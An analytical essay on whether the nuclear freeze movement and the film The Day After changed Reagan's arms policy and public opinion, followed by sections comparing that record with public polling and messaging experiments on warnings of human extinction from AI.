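The administration took the movement seriously. Wittner quotes David Gergen, the White House communications director, who recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, told Wittner that the movement could have undermined support for new weapons in Congress and affected the 1984 election. He chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and told them to speak against the freeze around the country. These are recollections, but memos from the time support them. Cortright (2022) quotes White House concern about an "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment" in his review of Henry Maar's history of the movement, *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*.

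Reagan's language changed soon after Senators Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982. On 17 April he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Some conservatives disliked the change. The activist Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", a remark that Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers exaggerated.

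The claim that protesters influenced Reagan's rhetoric passes the first two tests well. His rhetoric changed within weeks of their rise, and he addressed them directly. He already disliked nuclear weapons and might have said similar things later without the protesters, but he would have had less reason to say them in the spring of 1982.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf took part in the freeze movement as a student. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018), he argues that the Reagan administration wanted to modernise its nuclear forces before starting new arms talks, and that the freeze movement made it start sooner. Talks on long-range weapons opened in Geneva in late June 1982. Knopf found that protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, but that they could later help a president win the Senate's approval for a treaty.

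Knopf also tested his argument statistically. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) analyses when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, and finds that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant factor. But the evidence is limited because there were only a few large waves of protest. International tension could also cause both protest and a government's interest in talks, and a statistical analysis can correct for this only as well as it measures tension.

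European allies had already been pressing Reagan to negotiate. In May 1981, before the American freeze movement was large, Reagan hosted the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and then promised to pursue talks on missiles in Europe. Allied governments, which were worried about protests at home, therefore deserve some of the credit for his return to arms talks.

Wittner makes the much larger claim that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, when both superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 would have changed arms policy even without the marches of 1982.

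Mass opinion alone also does not explain the timing well. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 in which support for the freeze averaged 72 percent, almost exactly the same as in six polls from 1982. The movement's organisation and its support in Congress did grow in these years. A senator who had ignored a favourable poll in 1981 had more reason to worry about a local group that could fill his office with voters.

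### Missile defence as an answer to alarm

On 23 March 1983, six weeks before the House passed its freeze resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a proposed defence against missiles. The freeze campaign's success may have helped bring about the plan, though most campaigners opposed it.

McFarlane was in charge of the campaign against the freeze. He began to favour missile defence in autumn 1982, partly because the freeze was gaining support in Congress, according to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*. He then drafted the announcement, which Reagan rewrote by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars*. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote in a memoir excerpted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation that the speech provided "a potent argument" against the freeze movement, and that many Americans found a shield more appealing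 than a freeze.

McFarlane had other reasons too, since the Geneva talks were stalled and he feared that the Soviet Union might pull far ahead in missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had already taken the idea of missile defence to Reagan in September 1982. Reagan had long objected to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side stays safe by being able to destroy the other, and a missile shield seemed to offer an alternative. He would probably have backed some research on missile defence even without the freeze movement. Public alarm more plausibly affected when he announced the plan and how he presented it.

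Shultz gave no measurements to support his claim about the public, and the polls Wittner cites suggest that SDI did not reduce support for the freeze. People could want both, since both were meant to reduce the danger of nuclear war. SDI may have done more to help politicians who opposed the freeze, because it gave them an alternative to offer worried voters. Kevin Hopkins's draft speech for the night of *The Day After* would have offered that alternative by telling viewers about a future missile defence just before they watched a nuclear attack on Kansas City. Santese's *The SDI* (2024) examines the initiative as a further challenge for the antinuclear movement.

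A frightening warning can make people want protection without making them want disarmament. Campaigners who showed that deterrence might fail also unintentionally made an argument for missile defense. In the later 1980s, they and their allies in Congress devoted much of their effort to cutting the budget of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program.

### What Reagan wrote about The Day After

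*The Day After* is the best-known case in which a warning may have changed a leader's mind. The historian David Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Intondi (2024) reviewed Craig's book, *Apocalypse Television: How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*.

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the public saw it. Reagan (1983) wrote in his diary that evening that it was "powerfully done" and very effective, and that it "left me greatly depressed". People often quote only those last words. He also noted that the film had cost $7 million and that ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising slots, and he could understand why. He could not say whether it would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the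 country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

The diary entry is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, since he had little reason to exaggerate in private. It is much weaker evidence that the film changed his policy. He had already believed both of the entry's conclusions for years, and a supporter of the MX could have written the same entry. He mentioned no new proposal to Moscow and no doubts about his existing policies.

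The film could have influenced Reagan, but the timing does not suggest a sudden change of mind. Eighteen months before he saw it, he had already said that nobody could win a nuclear war. On 31 October, three weeks after he saw it at Camp David, his deputy secretary of state, Kenneth Dam, gave a speech that showed no sign of a change, describing the Soviet Union as the greatest threat to American and world security.

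That autumn Reagan told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose getting rid of all nuclear weapons. Wittner connects this remark to the protests under way in America and Europe. It suggests that Reagan had political pressure in mind, but his proposal went far beyond what the freeze campaign was asking for. The film could have encouraged him, but he did not mention it in the words Wittner quotes.

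Reagan would probably have pursued arms talks without seeing *The Day After*. He had already signed a directive in January 1983 that made arms control one of four subjects to pursue with Moscow, along with human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*. The film may have made arms control seem more urgent to him, but nobody can measure how much because several other frightening events happened in the same three months.

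### Why Reagan changed his tone

In a televised speech about the Soviet Union on 16 January 1984, Reagan stressed the superpowers' common interest in avoiding nuclear war and called 1984 "a year of opportunities for peace". In *The Reagan Reversal*, the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that the speech was the turning point in his Soviet policy, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* summarises and disputes her argument.

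Fischer considers three explanations for the change in Reagan's policy. Reagan may have wanted to look moderate in an election year, or McFarlane and Shultz may have taken control from a passive president. She prefers the third, that Reagan himself changed course after a series of shocks. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September. Reagan then saw *The Day After* and had a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war. In November, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, the Soviet military put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert.

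In Fischer's argument, the film played a part in the change, but its effect is harder to isolate because Reagan would have experienced three other events even if he had missed it. The downing of the airliner had shown how a mistake could kill hundreds of people. The briefing concerned real American war plans, and Able Archer seemed to show that Soviet leaders might mistake an exercise for an attack.

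Reagan's diary also gives more direct evidence of concern about Soviet fears than of a lasting effect from the film. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government should tell them nobody intended to attack them. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), he also discussed a private channel to Moscow with Shultz that day. Both came two days before ABC showed *The Day After*, so the public's reaction to the broadcast cannot have prompted them.

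Historians disagree about how close Able Archer came to causing a war. H-Diplo's *Article Review 1024* discusses an article that questions whether there was a real war scare. Reagan's beliefs about what Soviet commanders were thinking, though, matter more for explaining his motives than whether those beliefs were accurate.

The Hoover Institution's writer thinks that Reagan changed tactics but kept the same strategy. Reagan had talked about seeking peace through strength since the 1970s. He opened the January speech by saying that the United States had rebuilt its defences, and only then turned to common interests. On this reading, he had always intended to negotiate once he could do so from a stronger position.

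The order of the speech and the directive of January 1983 support the theory that Reagan planned from the start to frighten Moscow into negotiating. But the theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can count every threat as preparation for talks and every friendly gesture as the result. It also doesn't explain why Reagan became worried in November that the Soviets were afraid of him, since he should have expected their fear if he had planned to cause it.

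On the evening of the speech, Reagan wrote that he and his staff had crafted it "to counter Soviet propaganda that we are not sincere" about peace and arms reductions, according to the Office of the Historian's *158. Editorial Note*. He complained that television reporters were explaining the speech as politics. Yet Reagan's stated motive also involved public opinion. Soviet propaganda mattered because many people in America and Europe already doubted that he wanted peace. Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, had prepared a plan for the speech that began with "important domestic constituencies" (Matlock, 1984, *Action Plan for President's Speech*).

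Reagan won 49 of the 50 states that November against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, which shows that the movement could not punish Reagan for refusing a freeze. Cortright argues that Reagan won partly by presenting himself as a peace candidate, and that the freeze movement had created the climate for this. Reagan had softened his tone and met the Soviet foreign minister shortly before the vote. Maar thinks the defeat did the freeze campaign "irreparable damage", while Cortright points out that membership of SANE and similar groups kept rising.

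The 1984 election may explain some of Reagan's friendlier language, but it cannot explain why he pursued deeper nuclear cuts in his second term, when he could not run again, than in his first. Melvyn Leffler (2018) writes in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* that many of Reagan's advisers disliked his wish to abolish nuclear weapons. If Reagan had adopted the cause only to win votes, he could have dropped it after the election.

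### Protest, missiles and the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty has the clearest documented connection to protest, but most of the protesters were European. NATO planned to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Europe from 1983. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union removed its own intermediate-range missiles from Europe and Asia.

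Reagan later wrote that the idea "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands of people were protesting. Edwin Meese and McFarlane also said the offer helped answer the protesters. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, reports that Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that officials had taken the idea from her movement's banners.

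Several officials wanted the Soviets to refuse the zero option. Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called it "a formula for stalemate" that would let the United States deploy its missiles. The missiles began to arrive in late 1983, despite the protests, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. But six years after Reagan made the offer, he and Gorbachev signed a treaty based on it.

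Protesters therefore helped shape the treaty's terms, through officials who were trying to defeat them. Without the protests, the administration might have made a more modest offer, perhaps letting each side keep some missiles. But supporters of bargaining from strength can point out that the United States had missiles to give up in 1987 only because it had ignored the protesters in 1983.

Neither account explains why Moscow accepted. The offer had been available since 1981, and the missiles had been in Europe for more than a year before Gorbachev took office. Wittner, writing for the History News Network, argues that the American build-up made things worse, with relations frozen until early 1985 and Andropov insisting on Soviet military strength. In her later book, *The Myth of Triumphalism*, Fischer also rejects the idea that American pressure forced the change. She credits a Soviet reform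 movement that had grown for decades, and argues that Reagan's early policies made reform harder.

Activists may also have influenced the Soviet side. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista traces how scientists and doctors from both blocs promoted arms control in Moscow. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar groups. Western sympathy was useful to him, so he had reason to flatter them, but he did meet their leaders often and stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a time without waiting for Reagan. The scientists and doctors mostly offered ideas and ways to verify an agreement, so this history is better evidence that experts could persuade a receptive leader than that frightening the public worked.

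Reagan's own views also mattered. Freeman argues in *Dreams for a Decade* that Reagan and Gorbachev were nuclear abolitionists outside the protest movements, and that abolitionists in government and on the streets together moved the superpowers from limiting their weapons to reducing them. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, to the laboratory and Reagan refused. If fear of nuclear war had helped Reagan sell missile defence in 1983, it had also strengthened the programme that prevented an agreement at Reykjavik.

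## What this record suggests for warnings of extinction from AI

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a public post that accused the leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on making AI systems follow human intentions, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views on X within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

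That number is similar to the audience of *The Day After*, but a view on social media can last only a second, and one person can account for several views. Even so, the September warnings are probably the closest AI equivalent to the film's broadcast in November 1983.

### The wish for another The Day After

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco area in April where experts discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said there was already plenty of research on how AI could evade human control, and that the field now needed people to explain it to the public.

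The online essay *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster* proposes a feature film, pointing out that more than 100 million Americans saw *The Day After* (1983), that it reportedly depressed Reagan and contributed to his change of policy, and that films about climate change also affected public attitudes. The technology ethicist Tristan Harris compares *The Day After* with *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary in which he appears. According to Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'*, he was impressed that so many people "watched the same movie at the same time".

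Harris's point about timing is stronger than the claim about Reagan, which rests largely on a diary entry that fits the policies he already had. In 1983 people thought more about nuclear war partly because everyone around them was discussing the film, and a documentary that people watch on different evenings will not easily reproduce that. Neither argument refutes the surveys, which found almost no change in policy opinions.

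Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want to mobilise the public over AI but advise against leading with extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They treat *The Day After* as an exception, and think it changed opinion because people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But researchers at the time did not find that change in opinion. The argument that people avoid reminders of death should also apply to a film about nuclear war, yet tens of millions of people chose to watch it.

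*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, rejects the comparison for a different reason. It argues that treating AI like the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. This concern is about policymakers, so opinion polls from the 1980s can't settle it.

### How alike the two dangers are

By 1983 nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and most Americans already believed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Nobody has seen an AI system take control from people, so beliefs about that danger should be less settled and, in Bartels's model, easier to change. The finding that warnings hardly moved opinion is therefore less likely to apply to AI. But a danger without a precedent is easier to dismiss as science fiction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could pick up to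 three likely causes of human extinction, and nuclear war still came first, with 55 percent.

The Soviet Union gave frightened Americans a reason to want more missiles. An AI system that escaped human control would also threaten the country that built it, so fear of it need not make anyone want a more powerful one. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that more people were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent). China also now fills much of the Soviet Union's role. The political group America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. In 1982, 60 percent did not trust the Soviets to honour a freeze. The finding that people support restraint only if a rival does not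 gain from it therefore seems likely to apply to AI too.

Critics of nuclear winter argued about the amount of smoke but accepted that the bombs themselves would kill millions. AI experts disagree about more than that. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, while one expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) replied that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. This disagreement makes the public less likely to accept warnings about AI as readily as it accepted that nuclear war would be terrible.

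Some of the people warning about AI also work for the companies building it, a problem Sagan did not have. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's statement for "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

A nuclear freeze would not have taken away anything its supporters used. By contrast, 27 percent of Americans use AI every day, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. A measure that takes away tools people like is therefore less likely to win the broad support the freeze had, though a ban on future systems might avoid this problem. People also have more immediate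 reasons to want restraint on AI. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025.

The campaigns' demands are more alike. "Pause" and "ban" are as easy to grasp as "freeze", and as open to interpretation. Freeze campaigners could count missiles, but a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has to define something nobody has built yet. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for such a ban would criminalise existing AI. The freeze campaign's problems with wording are therefore likely to recur.

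Citizens can also take much the same steps as in 1983, such as writing letters, signing petitions and voting, and they may have as little faith in them. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) cites Fox News polls in which 39 percent of voters in 2023 and 36 percent in 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. The question was about the government's ability, not the voter's own influence, but someone who thinks regulation will fail has little reason to campaign for it. Of the nuclear findings, the link between low efficacy and inaction is probably the most likely to apply to AI.

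### Experiments with AI warnings

Some critics of extinction warnings say they distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

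The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 or 7 percent of the range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, only about 3 percent of the range, and it was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of AI's present harms, compared with the control group.

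| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the fall in perceived impact suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. The only clearly significant change, +0.18, was in the opposite direction. People also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

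This is good evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individual readers from present harms. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it leaves open whether the warnings draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from those harms. The experiments are also limited as evidence about fear, because the capability question asked how likely people thought it was that AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it, not whether they were worried. Participants answered straight after reading, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

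In one study, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and asked people about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI. These questions are the most useful for comparison with *The Day After*, but the main article doesn't report their results. The data are public, so other researchers could analyse them.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on six themes, including extinction. They showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst, although extinction came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

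The survey's ranking of messages matters to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, but it does not show whether any message changed a reader's mind. Even the least popular message might have made people more willing to sign a petition than no message, and it is possible that the most popular had no effect. The survey also took place eleven months before Coxon's post, when few Americans had heard AI researchers give odds of extinction.

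Hopeful messages have had even less testing. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. The positive information lowered support for regulation. Sandman and Valenti had recommended a different kind of hope, which was confidence that people could solve the problem. A message about how much good AI will do may make restrictions seem less necessary.

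Nobody seems to have compared an extinction warning that includes a useful step with one that does not, so the advice to combine fear with efficacy still rests on health research and a few small nuclear studies.

### Polls before and after September 2026

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table combines its polls from April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), a late 2024 poll reported by MarketingProfs, and two polls from YouGov (2025).

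| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

In May 2023, between the first two polls, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Concern was slightly lower that November than in April, and it fell further the next year. The April poll followed another prominent warning, an open letter calling for a pause, so concern may already have been unusually high. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sharp rise that year in the share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. Respondents picked the top threats from a list, which measures how prominent a threat is in people's minds more than how much they worry about it, so the British and American results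 need not conflict.

By September 2026, American liberals were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, a difference hidden by the national average. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. The gap may be recent, since a Clearer Thinking survey of 403 people in October 2025 did not find that concern about AI was partisan. People may be following their politicians. Sanders proposed the ban, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes another senator on the left, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen, calling for "mandatory safeguards". Support for the nuclear freeze varied much less between social groups, so the public may not respond to AI as uniformly as it did to the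 freeze.

The parties are split on some questions about AI, but a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities in both thought the government had done too little to regulate it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

It is harder to tell what the September warnings changed. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but a single poll cannot show whether concern rose. It also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, six months earlier. This is weak evidence that the warnings failed, because a warning about extinction has no obvious bearing on daily life. In May, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too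 fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent said the same in an October AP-NORC poll. The pollsters and probably the wording differed, so the lower figure need not mean that opinion had softened, but most Americans already held this view before Coxon resigned.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) could run a better test. It interviewed the same 1,241 adults in February–March and again in June–July, so it has a record of their views from before the warnings. Asking them the same questions again would show who changed their minds.

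AI has probably become a higher priority for the public since June 2025, when Trippenbach's co-workers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that it ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence just before the midterms of November 2026. But the newsletter Transformer judged afterwards, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Sanders's ban had not become law by early December. The nuclear freeze campaign likewise won most of its ballot measures in 1982 without deciding many elections.

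### How wording changes support for a pause

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported in October that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it was proven safe. Eleven months later, Quinnipiac offered people four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent chose to slow down.

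Opinion need not have changed in between. Someone can approve of a pause when it is the only option and still prefer a slowdown when both are available. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both that and a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A campaign that says two-thirds of the public supports a halt is in much the same position as the freeze campaign was with its 72 percent.

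Smaller changes in wording may not matter much. In April 2023 YouGov asked three groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with an argument for the pause and 60 percent with arguments on both sides.

Mentioning a rival seems to matter more. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 19 percent of people wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. That rose to 33 percent after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, though two-thirds still did not choose speed. The poll had no comparison group, and its questions about China may have suggested which answer the pollster wanted. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

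Support for the nuclear freeze fell from 72 to 30 percent in 1982 when the question specified a Soviet advantage. Support in the AI polls looks firmer, but those polls only mentioned competition with China. No poll has been found that matches the 1982 question by asking whether people would support a pause that left China ahead.

Advocates can also word a survey question so that it suggests an answer. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a survey that described the economy as "already rigged for the elite" and then reported 64 percent agreement as a finding. ITIF is a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, but its complaint about this wording is fair.

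### Predictions for AI warnings

If the public responds to AI as it did to nuclear war, the following should be true.

| Prediction | Evidence on AI so far |
|---|---|
| A warning raises concern, and the effect fades within weeks or months | Partly tested: headlines changed beliefs at once, but nobody followed readers up |
| Concern about extinction does not displace concern about other harms | Tested and supported in three experiments |
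| Beliefs about the danger change more than support for policies | Half tested: Hoes and Gilardi reported the change in beliefs but not the policy results |
| Worry and hopelessness are separate, and only worry goes with political interest | Not tested |
| A warning leads to more action if it includes a step people think will work | Not tested |
| Support for a pause falls sharply if a rival would gain | Partly tested: mentioning China raised support for speed by 14 points |
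| Events change opinion more than warnings do | Not tested |

The prediction about events is the hardest to test because researchers can't run an experiment with a real AI disaster. Participants in a discussion of polling published by The Argument expected opinion to move quickly if a theoretical danger became real, and one feared that only "a crisis" would make AI matter more to voters. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan quickly increased support for defence spending. An AI accident could also lead the public to demand protection, as fear of missiles helped Reagan sell missile defence.

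The prediction about useful steps would be much easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an extinction warning or a neutral article, and give half of each group a specific action with evidence that it had worked before. They could then offer everyone a real petition, and ask them about worry and hopelessness a month later. If about 10 percent of people signed without a warning, roughly 1,800 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect a difference between 10 and 13 percent when comparing any two groups. That total of 7,200 is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.
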